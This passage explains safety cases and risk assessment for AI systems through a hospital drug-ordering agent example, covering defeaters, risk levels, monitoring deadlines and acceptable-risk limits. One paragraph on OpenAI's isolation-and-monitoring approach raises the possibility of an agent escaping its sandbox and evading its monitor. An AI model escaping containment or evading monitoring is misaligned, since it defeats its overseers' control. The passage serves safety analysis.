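A safety case combines the evidence and assumptions into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

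The safety case might claim that the hospital won't run out of a drug this winter. Three other claims support this: patients will need at most 120 doses a week, no two deliveries in a row will fail, and the agent will keep 120 doses in reserve. The evidence for these three is, in order, past demand, the supplier's record and a proof about the agent's program.

A defeater is a specific reason a step might fail, such as "demand reached 140 last winter". The hospital can answer it, for example by showing that the extra patients came from a ward that has since closed. It can change the claim to allow for 150 doses. Or it can record the defeater as a remaining doubt and decide whether the risk is tolerable.

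Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters central to their method, Assurance 2.0. They want each step to be deductive where possible, so that a claim must be true if the claims below it are true. Any gap then becomes another claim that somebody has to support. The search also counteracts the tendency of people making a safety claim to notice only the evidence in its favour.

Doubts add up quickly in a long argument. If each of the hospital's three supporting claims is 95% likely to be true, the main claim is at least 85% likely. If the main claim needs 20 such claims, the probability that all of them are true could be anywhere from zero to 95%, and it is 36% if they are independent. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise safety cases because one weak claim can invalidate the whole argument. They also warn that people who have to produce a favourable case may define the context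 too narrowly. If the hospital's case covers only its own patients, a shortage at the neighbouring hospital doesn't count as a defeater.

In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The accident is a reason to distrust careless safety cases, but his conclusion is also some evidence that careful ones are worthwhile.

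A harder problem is that someone can always think of another defeater, just as someone could always add to McCarthy's conditions for crossing a river. Bloomfield and Rushby say reviewers can stop when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. This avoids a lot of pointless work. For example, if a hospital has a week's reserve, reviewers don't need to find out whether a lorry might be an hour late. But reviewers who have never heard of double-strength vials may be just as confident, and stop too early.

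Counting defeaters doesn't solve this. Some engineers have expressed confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, such as eight out of ten. A team that thought of only two and answered both would score higher, with two out of two. The hospital could more usefully report who searched, how long they spent and when they last found something that changed the case.

### Risk assessment for AI systems

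Wisakanto and colleagues start from the other end, with the ways in which a system could cause harm. Their method has six main steps:

1. The assessors choose how detailed the assessment will be.
2. They work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and surroundings that allow it to act, and the parts of the world it can affect.
3. For each entry, they imagine that aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both harm from mistakes and harm from doing something dangerous well.
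4. They write scenarios as causal chains, working forward from the system or backward from the harm.
5. They estimate how severe and how likely each scenario is.
6. A spreadsheet converts the estimates into risk levels from 0 to 9 and produces a report.

Suppose the hospital's agent gains the ability to negotiate. The assessors might put the chance that it agrees to an exclusive contract at 1 in 10, the chance that the supplier then cuts off the neighbour as a result at 1 in 2, and the chance that this harms patients at 1 in 5. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100. The assessors would enter a broad band rather than the exact figure, because their estimates are rough. If they disagreed, they would compare their reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seemed justified after the discussion.

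The report's overall figure is the highest risk level found anywhere. This keeps a severe scenario from being averaged away, but the figure doesn't reflect how risks add up across scenarios. If 50 independent scenarios each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 5%, yet the overall figure would be the same as for a single scenario of the same severity. The report also shows how many scenarios fall into each band, so a careful reader could notice the difference.

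Wisakanto and colleagues say it is impossible to list every way AI could cause harm, so they aim for a broad sample of scenarios and accept less detail about each. They intend the upper levels of the taxonomy to be comprehensive, but offer the specific hazards only as examples for assessors to add to. As with STPA, a hazard can fit one of the categories without anyone thinking of it. They also say their method can't guarantee safety or completely deal with unknown unknowns. The spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing when they described it, and experts' favourable comments don't show how many real harms it would have caught.

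### Checking the assumptions during operation

Assumptions that held during the assessment may not hold later. Nuclear reviewers therefore ask whether a station will monitor its assumptions and detect problems in time. The hospital could do this with a few lines of code that stop the agent if weekly demand goes above 120 doses or two deliveries in a row fail.

Gradual changes are harder to detect. Suppose the share of late deliveries rises from 10% to 20%. A single late delivery would be unremarkable at either rate. On average, it takes almost 70 deliveries, or more than a year of weekly orders, before the evidence favours the new rate over the old one by 20 to 1. The hospital could act on weaker evidence, but it would have more false alarms.

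Ordinary operation may also never test an assumption. In the cold-store example, 200 normal deliveries gave no sign that a large one would overfill the store. A check can only use quantities somebody has decided to measure, and demand and deliveries both looked normal when the double-strength vials arrived. The hospital could monitor patients for unexpected reactions, which would reveal some problems nobody had foreseen, but only after the first patient had been harmed.

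A check is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem in its models' activity. If an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These checks look for dangerous behaviour rather than failed assumptions in a formal model, but a similar rule, with a deadline and a pause if nobody is sure, would suit the hospital. The two 30-minute limits add up to an hour, which hardly matters for weekly orders, but a robot that chooses a move twice a second would make 7,200 moves in that time.

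### Who decides what risk is acceptable

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. No model can calculate which risks are unacceptable, so people still have to decide that.

Aviation regulators allow each type of catastrophic system failure about once in a billion flight hours. This limit began as a policy judgement. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to be no worse, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. By the 3/*n* rule, showing through testing alone that one of these failures is rare enough would take three billion hours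 without a failure, or about 340,000 years, so regulators also rely on analysis and on evidence of how engineers built the system.

As a guide, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk has to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

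A limit on each person's risk doesn't settle how to treat disasters. In a population of 60 million, an annual risk of death of one in a million for each person could mean about 60 separate deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year that everybody dies. Many people would consider the second much worse.

An AI agent may also benefit some people while putting others at risk. The hospital's large order protected its own patients but endangered its neighbour's, so both groups have a claim to be heard in the public deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues want. If a developer sets the limit, calculates the risk and then judges the result, an "acceptable" risk may be acceptable only to the developer.

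### How OpenAI words its claims

OpenAI limits its claims partly by choosing which harms to cover. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria help a company set priorities, but they exclude harms that nobody yet knows how to measure, and harms that develop slowly and can be remedied.

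OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. The Californian definition includes only foreseeable risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so small drug shortages at a thousand separate hospitals would probably not count.

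OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. It says OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment, meaning the model's own tendency to behave as intended, to prevent harm during research. The company therefore relies heavily on isolating and monitoring models, and believes it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. At each stage, it assesses whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and has access to.

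This is much more informative than saying a model is safe, because it identifies a weak safeguard and what compensates for it. It also raises the question of whether the layers would fail separately, since an agent able to escape its isolated environment might also be able to avoid the monitor.

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning AI behaviour (The Standard, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, 2026). The company said that the reports did not show how often such behaviour occurs and did not cover all known cases. Nobody can calculate a rate from six incidents without knowing how many runs there were.

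### Rewriting "99.9% safe"

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's purchasing agent says the agent is "99.9% safe". If that means 99.9% of orders do no harm, a hospital that orders weekly has only about a 95% chance of a year without harm (0.999⁵²). But the figure might also come from a model like the following one.

The hospital starts with 120 doses in reserve, and its patients need at most 120 a week. Each delivery has at most a 1% chance of failing, even if the previous one failed. The agent orders enough each week to restore the reserve. The hospital can then run out only if two deliveries in a row fail. Ten weeks have nine pairs of consecutive deliveries, and each pair has at most a 0.01 × 0.01 chance of failing. The risk of running out during those ten weeks is therefore at most 0.09%, so "99.9% safe" is correct according to the model.

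Suppose the hospital's records show that at least one of these assumptions failed in two of the last 40 ten-week periods. That suggests a 5% chance of failure in the next period, although with so few cases the 95% upper limit is about 15%. If a failed assumption leads to a shortage 8% of the time, the total risk is about 0.5%. If it always leads to a shortage, the risk could be as high as 15%. A defensible claim would include all of these figures.

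| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harms covered | This hospital runs out of this drug. The claim excludes wrong doses, wasted stock and shortages at other hospitals. |
| Time horizon | The next ten weeks, after which the claim expires. |
| Agents modelled | The neighbouring hospital may order any amount up to the supplier's limit, and the supplier enforces that limit. The AI agent can only fill in the order form. |
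| Assumptions | The hospital starts with 120 doses in reserve, and patients need at most 120 a week. Each delivery has at most a 1% chance of failing, even after a failure. |
| Confidence | If the assumptions hold, the risk is at most 0.09%. They failed in two of the last 40 periods. Our best estimate of the total risk is 0.5%, but it could be as high as 15%. |
| Response to a failure | If demand exceeds 120 doses, two deliveries in a row fail or the supplier changes its limit, the agent stops the same day. A pharmacist places the orders until the hospital has reviewed the claim. |

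If the hospital and its patients' representatives had agreed to accept a risk of 1%, they could approve the agent based on the best estimate. They couldn't approve it if they wanted 95% confidence without relying on the 8% figure. In that case, doubling the reserve to 240 doses would probably help more than refining the model, because the extra doses would also cover many of the weeks when demand exceeds 120.
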